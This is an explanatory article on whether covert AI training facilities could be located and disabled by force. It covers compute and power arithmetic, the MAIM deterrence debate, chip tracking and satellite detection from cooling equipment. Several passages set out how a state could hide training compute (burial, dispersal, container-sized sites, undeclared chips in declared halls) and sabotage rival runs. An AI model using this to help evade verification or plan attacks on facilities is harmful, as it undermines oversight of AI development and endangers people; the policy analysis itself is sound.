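# Whether covert AI training facilities could be located and disabled by force

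## What a large training site consists of, and what finding and disabling it would mean

A covert AI training facility is a site where a government or company trains AI models while hiding the site, or what happens inside it, from states that are looking for it. Several proposals for international limits on AI, and one theory of deterrence between states, assume that a rival could find and destroy such a site. There may be no case to learn from yet. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, judged that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist. The evidence therefore comes mostly from ordinary AI data centres, which researchers know a good deal about, and from past experience with secret nuclear plants.

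### What happens in a training run

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, which is a very long list of numbers called weights. Software feeds in a batch of text or other data, compares the model's predictions with the actual continuation, works backwards to find how each weight should change to reduce the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly. It repeats this with new batches for weeks or months. Inference, the use of a finished model, requires less coordination among chips, because a small group can answer one user's question without waiting for any other group.

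A large training site needs so many chips because training takes so much arithmetic. Researchers measure this arithmetic in FLOP, the number of individual operations. xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> of them, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Chips are usually compared with Nvidia's H100, a data-centre processor. Scher and colleagues' tables imply that one H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second. At that rate, a single chip would need almost 16,000 years to train Grok 4, and 100,000 chips would need 58 days.

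Training a large model also takes many chips because the model doesn't fit in one chip's memory. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, and an H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes. Engineers therefore split each copy of the model across many chips, and they run many copies in parallel on different data. After each step, the copies must combine their corrections to the weights before any can continue, so one slow chip or bad cable can hold up thousands of other chips.

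The links between chips matter nearly as much as the chips themselves. Servers typically hold four or eight chips each. On the research supercomputer in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), a chip can exchange data with its neighbours inside the server at 900 gigabytes a second, while the connection between two servers carries about 50 gigabytes a second. Layers of switches join the servers. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) cites a reference design in which 8,192 chips need 256 switches in one layer and 36 in the next. Copper cable between racks works up to about 3 metres, and the optical cable that serves the lower layer of switches reaches roughly 50 metres, so designers pack the equipment tightly.

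Such a machine breaks often. Meta used 16,384 H100s to train its 405-billion-weight model, and Teague and colleagues note that the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days of that training, about one every three hours. Many of the common repairs are manual, such as reseating a plug or cleaning dust off a fibre. Operators cope by keeping spares and by saving checkpoints, copies of the partly trained model from which the run can resume. The 504-chip cluster in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) has three spare servers out of 63 and a separate network for moving data and checkpoints to and from storage. A large training site therefore also needs technicians, spare parts and stored checkpoints, and the checkpoints can be kept in another building.

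### Heat and the equipment that removes it

Nearly all the electricity that enters a training site leaves it as heat, because chips produce only information, which carries away practically no energy. A smelter, by contrast, stores some of the energy it uses in the metal it produces. A site whose computers draw 10 MW must remove about 10 MW of heat continuously throughout the training run.

The heat is also unusually concentrated. One current Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two metres tall, holds 72 processors and uses more than 100 kW, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Fans alone cannot remove that much heat, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates mounted on the chips and passes the heat to water, which carries it to chillers or cooling towers outdoors. The site also needs either a substation to take power from the grid or its own power plant, and it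 usually has rows of diesel generators for backup. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of AI data centres relies on the combination of cooling equipment, generators and substation to tell these buildings from warehouses and factories.

A large training site can take up relatively little floor space. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce AI treaties, a facility for 10,000 H100s fits in roughly 2,000 square metres, and one for 100 fits inside a 12-metre container.

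### From chips to megawatts

Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). Epoch AI takes the peak rate at which all the chips at a site could perform 8-bit operations and divides it by the rate for one H100, 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> a second. The result measures the site's capacity, not how well the chips are used.

As a rough rule, a server needs 1 kW of electrical power per H100 chip. The chip alone has a rated maximum of 700 watts, and the rest of the server adds to that. NVIDIA lists its eight-chip H100 server at a maximum of about 10.2 kW, or 1.3 kW per chip. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) measured the power draw of a server of this type while it trained image and language models. The highest draw was 8.4 kW, just over 1 kW per chip.

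| H100 chips | Power at 1 kW per chip | Time to perform 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Time to perform 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP (about Grok 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 117 days | 160 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | 16 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 1.2 days | 19 months |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | under 3 hours | 58 days |

The times assume 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations per chip per second and ignore the efficiency that large clusters lose to communication. The table includes a 10<sup>24</sup> column because Scher and colleagues would ban training above that amount. A hidden site of 1,000 chips could violate the treaty they propose, even though it would be too slow to be useful for repeating Grok 4's training. The size of the facility that searchers have to find therefore depends on what they are trying to prevent, and it shrinks over time as training methods improve.

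One kilowatt per chip is a low figure for a whole site. Epoch AI multiplies server power by 1.14 to cover other computing equipment, which brings 100,000 H100s at their rated maximum to about 145 MW. Teague and colleagues estimate about 150 MW. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, gives 130 MW, which includes only the servers' rated power. None of these figures includes cooling. Epoch AI by default adds another 20% for the largest cloud companies and 40% for everyone else, which brings its total to roughly 175 to 205 MW. Careful estimates for the same 100,000 chips can therefore range from 100 MW to 200 MW. This difference hardly matters for judging whether a facility resembles a supermarket or a small city, but it matters a lot for estimating the smallest site that a satellite can reliably pick out.

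The type of chip also affects how much power a site needs. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* puts Huawei's Horinger site in China, which runs on Huawei's own Ascend chips, at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW, or about 2 kW per H100-equivalent. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which uses newer American chips, needs about 0.85 kW. A state that had to build its secret project from less efficient chips would have to supply more than twice as much power, and hide more than twice as much heat, for the same computing.

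Today's largest sites are far bigger than any that a plausible plan would try to hide. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), in its November update, ranks the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, first with about 1,037 MW for computing equipment, ahead of Colossus 2 with 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, with 824 MW. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. The site figures are estimates, and Epoch AI expects about four in five of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Ranked by computing capacity, Colossus 2 is first with 1.1 million H100 equivalents.

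A covert training site could be much smaller than Colossus 2 and still be a concern. The most powerful AI data centre in the world in September 2024 had 100,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI, which is less than a tenth of the capacity of Colossus 2. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power, 100 MW would cost nearly $4 billion and 10 MW about $380 million, before any spending on secrecy.

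### Three kinds of covert facility

People who argue about secret AI projects often mean different things. One is a building that outsiders don't know about, such as a new hall in a closed military zone. To find it, a searcher would have to pick it out from everything across a whole territory that draws power or gives off heat, or learn of it from suppliers, workers or defectors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, warns that inspectors would struggle to find well-concealed data centres with strong operational security.

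Other facilities are in plain view, but their purpose is undisclosed or misstated. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter, since a smelter already has the heavy transmission lines that a large data centre needs and a government could have refitted one in secret. Buildings that are obviously data centres present a milder form of the same problem. Epoch AI reports that even after a complete physical analysis of a site, it sometimes cannot tell who is using the computers, or what share of them.

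A declared data centre could also hide a forbidden workload. Its location and contents are known, and the owner says the chips are serving customers or modelling the weather, but some of them are training a forbidden model. A large site can run many jobs at once, so the other chips may be doing what the owner says. A declared site could also contain undeclared chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists several ways to hide them, such as putting them among the reported chips in a server room, in an area that supposedly holds none, or in a secret room, or moving them around during an inspection.

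Which of these is hardest depends on whether the searchers can get inside. With inspectors on site, Koopmanschap and Barten consider a declared data centre manageable because the authorities can cut its power as a last resort. They expect the search for unknown buildings to fail first as facilities get smaller. A rival state with no inspectors has nearly the opposite problem. It can photograph a large declared campus every day but learn very little about the computation, because the chips, chillers and substation are the same whichever job is running. If it attacks anyway, it destroys the ordinary computing along with the forbidden part.

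### What "located" can mean

An analyst who says a secret project can be located may mean only that somebody would notice missing chips. For instance, manufacturers' sales records might show that 100,000 chips went to a buyer who cannot account for them. That would be evidence of a possible project, and perhaps of the country behind it, but an air force still would not know where to strike.

Finding a suspected site may not be enough. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency can obtain satellite images of a building whose size, heat and security all fit a uranium enrichment plant, but such images typically remain only suggestive, so the agency needs firmer evidence before it accuses anyone. Scher and colleagues plan for the same gap for AI by having people inspect a site in person after other methods raise suspicion.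 Without a right of entry, the only substitutes for inspection are spies, intercepted communications and guesswork.

In the demanding sense, finding a site means identifying it well enough to attack. The attacker must believe that the facility is training AI, that the training is of the kind it wants to stop, and that the relevant chips are there now. Scher and colleagues' treaty would allow force only on "credible evidence" of such activity, so the evidence must cover what the site is used for as well as where it is. The attacker also needs to know which halls hold the training run, and knowing the campus is not enough to identify them. Epoch AI's definition of a data centre covers groups of buildings up to about 10 km apart, and the Abilene site alone spreads over 3.5 square kilometres.

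### What "disabled" can mean

The mildest way to disable a training site is to interrupt it for days. The operators repair the damage and resume the run from its last checkpoint, losing the downtime and the work done since that checkpoint. Meta's cluster had smaller interruptions of this kind about eight times a day. Unless an attacker can keep repeating it, such an interruption barely delays the finished model.

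Disabling a site for months requires damage that the owner cannot repair with spare parts on hand. Construction times give a rough idea of how long rebuilding could take. Epoch AI cites about two years for the Abilene campus to reach its planned size, and a reported 122 days for Colossus 1, the predecessor of Colossus 2. The companies behind both projects could order chips and equipment openly and build in peacetime. A government under attack could do neither, although it might have an empty building ready elsewhere.

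Ending the project would take more than stopping its current training run. In a comparison of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, Epoch AI separates the cost of final training runs from total spending on research computing, which also pays for experiments. If an attack destroyed the machines, the project's owner would still have what it learned from its experiments and any checkpoints stored elsewhere. To end the project for good, an attacker would have to deprive the owner of its chips, the means of getting more, the saved models and the people who know how to use them, or persuade the owner to give up.

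## The main views on whether force could work

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that missiles or drones can wreck a data centre. They disagree about whether an attacker would know where to aim and how soon the owner could recover. Some writers think large AI projects are so exposed, and so slow to replace, that a threat to attack them is credible. Others agree that an attacker could find and hit the biggest sites but expect a determined government to rebuild. Still others expect small hidden sites to escape detection and want governments to track chips instead. Some people hold parts of more than one of these views.

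### Large projects are exposed and slow to replace

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the best-known early proposal. In a 2023 op-ed for *TIME*, he called for an international moratorium on training the most advanced AI models. If a country outside the agreement violated it, he wrote, the signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Airstrikes were a backup to other controls, as he also wanted governments to track sales of AI chips and to lower the limit on training compute when methods improved.

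MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, a 2025 essay on a later theory of deterrence, says the theory assumes that outsiders can tell when AI development reaches some dangerous level, and that an attack at that point would keep anyone from creating smarter-than-human AI. Preventing that is much harder than destroying a building.

Yudkowsky had in mind a group of countries enforcing a rule they had agreed on. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) described a threat that two rivals could make against each other without any agreement. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

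Their argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work. A state that had it alone might overpower every other state, perhaps even by neutralising their nuclear weapons. Its rivals couldn't rely on a promise not to, and they would also be in danger if the state lost control of the AI. They would therefore rather sabotage the project than let it finish. If they can sabotage it, a state that tries to build superintelligence alone must expect to fail, so it has a reason to hold back or negotiate.

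The sabotage would come in steps, which strategists call an escalation ladder. A state might begin with covert tampering, move on to open cyberattacks and then kinetic strikes (physical attacks, such as by missile or drone), and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the other side a chance to back down. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* includes both energy infrastructure and the computers themselves among the physical targets.

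All of this depends on the sabotage working. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that it currently would work, mainly because the projects are so large. Leading AI development needs hardware worth billions of dollars, in buildings too big and hot to put underground easily. A 100 MW site, which would cost nearly $4 billion, fits that description much better than a 10 MW site. But a 10 MW site could still exceed the training limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty in little more than a day.

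Hendrycks and Khoja also describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax, so a well-resourced state can obtain their secrets. This access helps a state find targets as well as carry out cyberattacks. A spy inside the company or an intruder in its network can learn what job a computer is running, which satellite images can't show. This applies less to a covert project under military guard, because their description is of commercial companies.

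In their view, a powerful state could also cut off a rival's supply of top AI hardware, perhaps for years, because the supply chains are so easy to disrupt. An owner who had lost 100,000 chips might then be unable to replace them, even with the money to rebuild and an empty building ready.

An owner could protect itself against all of these dangers, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to take so much time and effort that the project would fall behind its rivals. This may be the most important part of their case, since it holds even if protection is possible. However, the argument assumes a close race. A state secretly violating a treaty that halted advanced AI everywhere would have no fast competitor, so it would have time to dig tunnels.

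Recent wars support the claim that data centres are exposed. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Connor Martin reports in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* that in October Ukrainian drones took out three data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian internet company, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukraine's data centres. These commercial facilities were not built to be secret, so the attacks are good evidence of what happens once an attacker knows a facility's location, but not of how it would find a covert one.

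Critics have often argued that MAIM compares poorly with nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme, rather than on retaliating after an attack. The saboteur therefore doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike. Nor does anyone have to know who carried out the sabotage, because a developer who expects to lose the project has reason to hesitate whoever is responsible. This reply answers several objections, but it makes detection more important, because a state has to find a project in time to stop it.

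There is also disagreement about how much time a saboteur would have. The clearest trigger that Hendrycks and colleagues propose is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no people involved. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from the start of a recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave room to act. The MIRI essay responds that others find a much faster recursion plausible, and that the point when automated researchers start work is the latest anyone could wait. Running thousands of these researchers would also largely involve inference rather than training, so a saboteur who looked only for one large training run might miss part of the activity it feared.

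### Strikes buy time, but the project recovers

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's 2025 article *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a reply to Hendrycks and colleagues, compares AI sabotage with the conditions that made nuclear deterrence effective. A government under nuclear attack can see the missiles coming, knows who launched them, and can be confident that enough of its own weapons will survive and reach their targets. A government that wanted to stop a rival's AI project would have much less information. AI improves in small steps, none as unmistakable as a missile launch. The project might be underground or spread over several places, and even if it were in full view, outsiders could misjudge what the AI could do.

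An attack might also fail to stop the project. The owner could rebuild the data centre or move the training to another one, and Wildeford and Delaney think a military that was motivated enough might have put its computers in hardened sites from the start. They present most of this only as possibilities. They don't estimate how large a concealed site could be or how long rebuilding would take, and they stress how little anyone knows about how such attacks would go.

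Wildeford and Delaney see that uncertainty as itself a reason to doubt the threat. They point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on a data centre would be even more provocative. A leader who might be starting a nuclear war would want to be fairly sure of success. The target could exploit this by threatening massive retaliation, hardening its sites and making the state of its AI development hard to judge. An attacker therefore needs better evidence to strike a nuclear power than to strike a small country with one large data centre.

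The MIRI essay, one of a series whose contributors speak only for themselves, reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. It uses deterrence theory's standard distinction between denial, which means convincing an opponent that an effort will fail, and punishment, which means making the opponent regret the effort even if it succeeds. Sabotage of an AI project is meant as denial. To deter a government that badly wants superintelligence, sabotage would have to make failure almost certain, and the essay concludes that none of the available methods would.

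Tampering with a training run would set the owner back somewhat. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice the damage and go back to the last good checkpoint. Malicious software that destroys equipment could do more lasting harm. One famous example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, though the MIRI essay says it damaged only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. AI computers differ in design and belong to several organisations, which makes it harder for one piece of software to reach them all. An owner who spotted the attack could also switch off the power.

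Bombs and drones have the same problem with coverage, according to the essay. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a project has five equal sites and the attacker has an 80% chance of finding and disabling each one, independently of the others. The attacker will disable four on average, but has only a 33% chance of disabling all five. Even at 95% per site, that chance is only 77%. If one site survives and can carry on alone, a training run that would have taken three months on the whole network takes 15 months. The attack delays the project by a year, or longer if the chips are hard to replace, but doesn't end it.

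The essay also draws on tabletop exercises in which participants play the governments of the United States and China. In two of these, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, players have commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects covertly. Development slowed but continued, and the essay's author has never seen a game in which espionage, cyberwarfare or even strikes halted it. The sample is small, as the author admits. The results also depend on what players and referees already believe about sabotage, so the games are weak evidence about real attacks. In a quantitative model from July 2026, attacks on computing hardware likewise delay development, by roughly one to five years.

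The huge stakes that are supposed to explain why a state would risk sabotaging its rival also complicate the case for MAIM, because they give the rival an equally strong reason to absorb the damage and try again. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, add that a state loses its programme whether it halts the work itself or is attacked, so it may as well continue and risk an attack. But a government that stops early keeps the billions it would have spent on a data centre that is later destroyed. The MIRI essay similarly says that a high risk of losing a massive investment might deter cautious leaders.

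Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't have to stop a determined state to be useful. Repeated sabotage would slow the project, and guarding against it would use up resources that could have gone into research. A state that continued after several warnings would also have revealed its intentions. They hope to hold off dangerous projects for some years, until governments have a more stable, verifiable arrangement.

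The two camps are closer on the facts than their titles suggest, and they disagree partly about what counts as success. A two-year delay could be very valuable to a government that was about to conclude a treaty or expected to catch up in the meantime. It would be worth much less to Yudkowsky's coalition, which wanted to prevent anyone from building the technology and would have to find and strike the project again each time it recovered.

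A reader defending MAIM in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article concedes that AI development may come to need less centralised computing, and that governments may harden or conceal their projects. The commenter argues that states should then work to keep their projects vulnerable to one another. They could agree to keep concentrating their computers and to disclose how many they have and what the computers are doing. That might keep declared projects within reach of an attack, but it would not help against a covert project, because its owner has already decided against being vulnerable.

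### Hidden capacity and the case for counting chips

People focused mainly on enforcing a treaty tend to worry more about undetected sites than about rebuilt ones. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that detection is the first thing to fail as facilities shrink. The container of 100 H100s they describe could break the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty in about four months, and no air force could treat every container with a power cable as a suspected site.

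In their survey of ways to verify AI agreements, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart put more trust in tracking chips than in searching for secret sites, because far fewer places can make the chips than can house them. Almost any government can build a warehouse and connect it to the grid, but only a handful of factories can make the most advanced AI chips, and those factories depend on specialised machines and memory from a few other suppliers. Inspectors stationed at the factories could record every chip before a buyer could hide it.

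A chip count also puts an upper bound on the computing power of a secret project, even if nobody knows where it is. Suppose that manufacturers had made chips equal to a million H100s and inspectors could account for 99% of them. If the missing chips, equal to 10,000 H100s, were all in one building, a secret project would need 19 months to repeat the training of Grok 4. But it could violate the draft treaty in about a day, so an audit good enough to prevent a rival from leaping ahead could still be far too loose to enforce a low limit.

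Tracking would also make a violation easier to prove. Scher and colleagues' treaty would require owners to keep all but the smallest groups of AI chips in declared, monitored facilities. An undeclared cluster would then break the rules whatever it was computing, so inspectors wouldn't have to show that it was training a forbidden model.

The MIRI essay reaches nearly the same conclusion, although it is about deterrence between rivals. It recommends that states draw their red lines much earlier, when advanced chips are made or gathered into data centres. Outsiders can watch a chip factory far more easily than they can judge whether a model is close to doing AI research on its own. The essay acknowledges that everyone would wait longer for some of the benefits of advanced AI.

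Counting chips is also difficult. Many were sold before anyone kept records of them, and a state with its own chip factories, such as China, can turn inspectors away. The method therefore needs cooperation that rivals may not give. Hendrycks and Khoja favour verification too, including checks on where chips are, but they doubt that governments will accept it without a strong reason, which they think the threat of sabotage provides.

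The MIRI essay argues that this seems circular. A threat works only if the state making it can tell when its rival crosses the line, but here the state could tell only after the threat had succeeded. A government could avoid this problem by threatening something it can already see, such as ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI. The essay describes this as a kind of blackmail that seems unprecedented and that states would have reason to resist.

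Force may still be necessary. Scher and colleagues keep it as a last resort, and if a count came up 50,000 chips short, someone would still have to find them. With chip tracking, searchers would know roughly how much computing to look for and perhaps which buyers to investigate. They would know much less if they started from satellite pictures of a whole country.

### The CNAS report and its headlines

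The idea of striking AI facilities reached a wider public in the late summer of 2026 through the report *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, wrote it for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its proposal is more modest than the coverage suggested. One of its nine recommendations is that the American government hold a scenario exercise to explore when and how it could intervene to keep China from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at a human level on a wide variety of tasks.

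Stokes recommends an exercise, one purpose of which would be to find out whether intervention makes sense. The options Stokes discusses include military strikes and sabotage by infiltration or cyberattack, and Stokes suggests that a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Collins (2026), on the technology site TechRadar, turned the recommendation into an instruction with the headline *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, which it attributes to a former Obama official. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, on the website Futurism, more accurately describes a call for readiness drills that cover responses up to and including strikes.

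Wilkins is less accurate about the report's starting point, describing it as an assumption that AGI is inevitable. Stokes declines to judge whether or when AGI will arrive. The report supposes that AGI is imminent or already exists in order to ask what would follow.

Stokes also disagrees with Hendrycks and colleagues about how much power a state gains by building AGI, which matters to the whole argument for sabotage. In the CNAS report, Stokes argues that such a state doesn't automatically dominate others, because it has to find valuable uses for the technology that are worth their cost, and it may not. If that is right, a rival has less to fear from losing the race and less reason to risk an attack.

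Stokes leaves the question of feasibility largely open. Wilkins quotes the observation that conventional munitions can destroy data centres, which is true of any data centre whose location the attacker knows. At an event in early September, Stokes said that the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such an attack. The report recommends a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI. Both proposals suggest that Stokes thinks the American government does not yet have the information it would need.

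### The facts on which the views depend

Much of the disagreement depends on facts that researchers can investigate or at least estimate, such as the size of the smallest site that outsiders can reliably detect. Hendrycks and Khoja are considering projects that cost billions, while Koopmanschap and Barten worry about ones that fit in a container. Both pairs could be right about their own cases. How much a cheat could do in one place before anybody noticed depends on whether outsiders can detect the sites in between.

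Whether force could work also depends on how many chips are missing. If only a few thousand are unaccounted for, a secret project cannot match the leading developers, however well it hides. If several hundred thousand are missing, a government could spread them across many sites too small for satellites to pick out, and searchers would have to rely on informants and intercepted messages.

Views also differ on how certain the intelligence would be. MAIM's defenders expect spies and hackers to find out what rival projects are doing, whereas Wildeford and Delaney expect governments to misread even projects that are in plain view. The evidence would have to persuade a leader who may face retaliation. Even if an analyst reasonably judged that a building was "probably" a secret AI site, a president might reasonably refuse to bomb a nuclear power on that basis.

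Burial and dispersal are the owner's main defences. Burial helps even when the attacker knows where the site is. Its value depends on how deep the owner can put the computers while still removing their heat, and on how much time and money that takes. Dispersal means the attacker must find more targets and may miss one, but the owner then needs connections between sites that are fast enough for training, or a training method that tolerates slow ones.

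A successful strike is more useful the longer the owner takes to recover. If the owner can replace its chips within a few months, the attacker has to keep finding and hitting new sites. But if a blockade of the supply chain holds for years, the effects of a single round of strikes might last as long as Hendrycks and Khoja's argument requires.

All of these answers depend on how fast compute needs fall. Suppose the computing needed for a given AI capability halved every year. A project that requires a 100 MW site today would need only about 3 MW in five years with the same chips. Satellites would easily find the larger site, but the smaller one might pass for an ordinary commercial building. A strike would also lose some of its value, because if it set the project back by two years, the owner would need only a quarter as many chips to start again.

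## What buildings, cooling, heat and electricity reveal

Much of what the public knows about spotting a data centre from outside comes from Epoch AI. Its work shows how much an outsider can learn about a large site whose owner isn't hiding it, but it is weaker evidence about covert sites, because a secretive owner can withhold or disguise many of the clues its analysts use.

### From a tip to a building

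Epoch AI's analysts usually begin with a tip, such as a company announcement, a news story or an entry in another group's database. For example, they learned from *The New York Times* about Amazon data centres in Mississippi. After reading that some were in Madison County, they searched the county in Google Earth and found a large patch of freshly cleared land, where the buildings matched those of an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana.

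If the analysts can't determine the location from pictures, they look for documents. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the permit often gives an address and the number and size of the generators. Someone looking for a secret site abroad would have no permits to read and perhaps no tip, so they would have to search a much larger area.

Once the analysts have a location, they follow the construction. Sentinel-2, a European satellite, takes frequent pictures that are free to use and sharp enough, with pixels 10 metres across, to show cleared land and new roofs. Sharper commercial pictures show foundations and steel frames. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, describes these stages in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Before the roof goes on, an analyst may be able to tell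 from the foundations how many rows of racks a hall will hold. Far less changes on the outside after the building opens. Satellite companies keep their old pictures, so an analyst who becomes suspicious later can still look back at the construction if a satellite photographed it.

A finished data centre can look like a warehouse, since both are large, flat-roofed boxes. Trucks and loading bays around the edges suggest a warehouse. At a data centre, an analyst would expect rectangular cooling units with fans on top, either on the roof or beside the walls, and rows of narrow generators without fans. There should also be a substation nearby, which in the United States is usually an open grey slab covered with metal boxes and cables. In China the substation is often inside its own building, so the analyst has to look for the cables coming out.

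Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence range of 30% to 79%. The figure was 15% in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. These percentages don't measure how often a search succeeds, because Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first and has focused on the United States. Still, a non-profit that buys commercial pictures has found roughly half of the world's AI computing capacity, and a major government should be able to find more.

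### Estimating a site's size from its fans

The next step is to work out how much power the site can use. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, told 404 Media that the team concentrates on cooling because it often has little other information about power. Nearly all the electricity becomes heat, so the amount of cooling equipment has to be roughly proportional to the power the computers use.

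An analyst first identifies the type of equipment. Air-cooled chillers are long boxes with many small fans, while cooling towers, which work by evaporating water, have a few much larger ones. The analyst then counts the units and measures the fans and the floor space that each unit takes up. Epoch AI has compared these measurements with the rated capacity of hundreds of cooling products, which lets it estimate how much heat a unit of a given type and size can remove. The rest is arithmetic:

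Computing power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead is a number slightly above one that accounts for heat from lights and power supplies, which the cooling system must also remove.

One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model gives the towers a combined cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, and the water flow listed in a permit for the site converts to about 212 MW. Dividing the model's figure by an assumed overhead of 1.1 gives about 191 MW that the computing equipment could draw. Adding 20% to that, as Epoch AI usually does for a company like Google, would bring the whole building to about 230 MW.

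The same example suggests that a smaller site might show very little. Each Omaha fan accounts for about 15 MW of cooling, so a 10 MW site could in principle manage with one, though its operator would probably install several smaller units and some spares. A 5.5-metre fan is about 18 pixels wide and easy to recognise in a picture with 30-centimetre pixels, but only about half a pixel wide in a free Sentinel-2 picture.

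Epoch AI says that a unit's true cooling capacity could be between half and twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. But the model was nearly exact in the two cases where Epoch AI obtained the true capacity, and its other results were between 77% and 118% of a reference figure. Epoch AI adjusted the model to fit those reference figures, so they are not an independent test of its accuracy.

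Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause much larger errors. When analysts mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers, the model gave 1.5 GW, which was implausible for a building of that size. They might not have noticed a mistake that produced a more believable number.

Other evidence can narrow the estimate. Epoch AI has six sources for the power of each building at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, including the substations, the cooling equipment, the gas turbines and direct reports. The resulting estimates range from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. For a covert site, an analyst might have only the cooling equipment. Converting megawatts into computing capacity would add more uncertainty, because some chips need far more power than others to do the same computing. Epoch AI normally infers the type of chip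 from the owner and the opening date, but the owner of a secret site may be unknown.

### Ajman and Memphis

FAS tested what images add to public statements about two large sites. The first was a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where the developer Khazna planned 20 halls of 5 MW each. Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground. A Sentinel-2 satellite image from the day before supports this, as it shows the outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed earth that later turned out to be a road.

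Khazna's next announcement was less accurate. On 21 April 2025 it reported that the "steel structures" were complete, but a picture from 3 April shows that the builders had not finished the foundations. Pictures from late May and June show what are probably concrete slabs being laid over the base layer, and the visible steelwork was only nearing completion in August. FAS allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna first expected the site to be running by the third quarter of 2025, but later gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase.

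The second site was xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis. The local authorities had offered xAI permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but pictures from spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and FAS counted 12 in a satellite picture from October. The spring pictures were taken from an aeroplane hired for the purpose, though FAS thinks a satellite could have done the same job. Aircraft can take sharper pictures, and at an angle, but a hostile state can keep them out of its airspace.

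Power estimates at Memphis were approximate. FAS noticed a third substation about the same size as one the city's utility had labelled 150 MW, and inferred that the third had a similar capacity. The utility's announcements later supported this. Estimates from the cooling equipment ranged from 200 to 500 MW, while the published figure was 300 MW. Such estimates can distinguish a giant site from a medium one, but they could easily be wrong by a factor of 1.5.

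In both cases FAS knew where to look, and it warns that the same kind of images might not reveal an unknown site. It limited its study to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW because smaller ones can fit inside existing buildings, and it thinks even very large data centres may look too generic to identify without a known location. Searching is also expensive for anyone without their own satellites. At the lowest price FAS gives, about $15 per square kilometre, one set of commercial images covering all of China would cost about $144 million, and the searcher would need new images whenever something might have changed.

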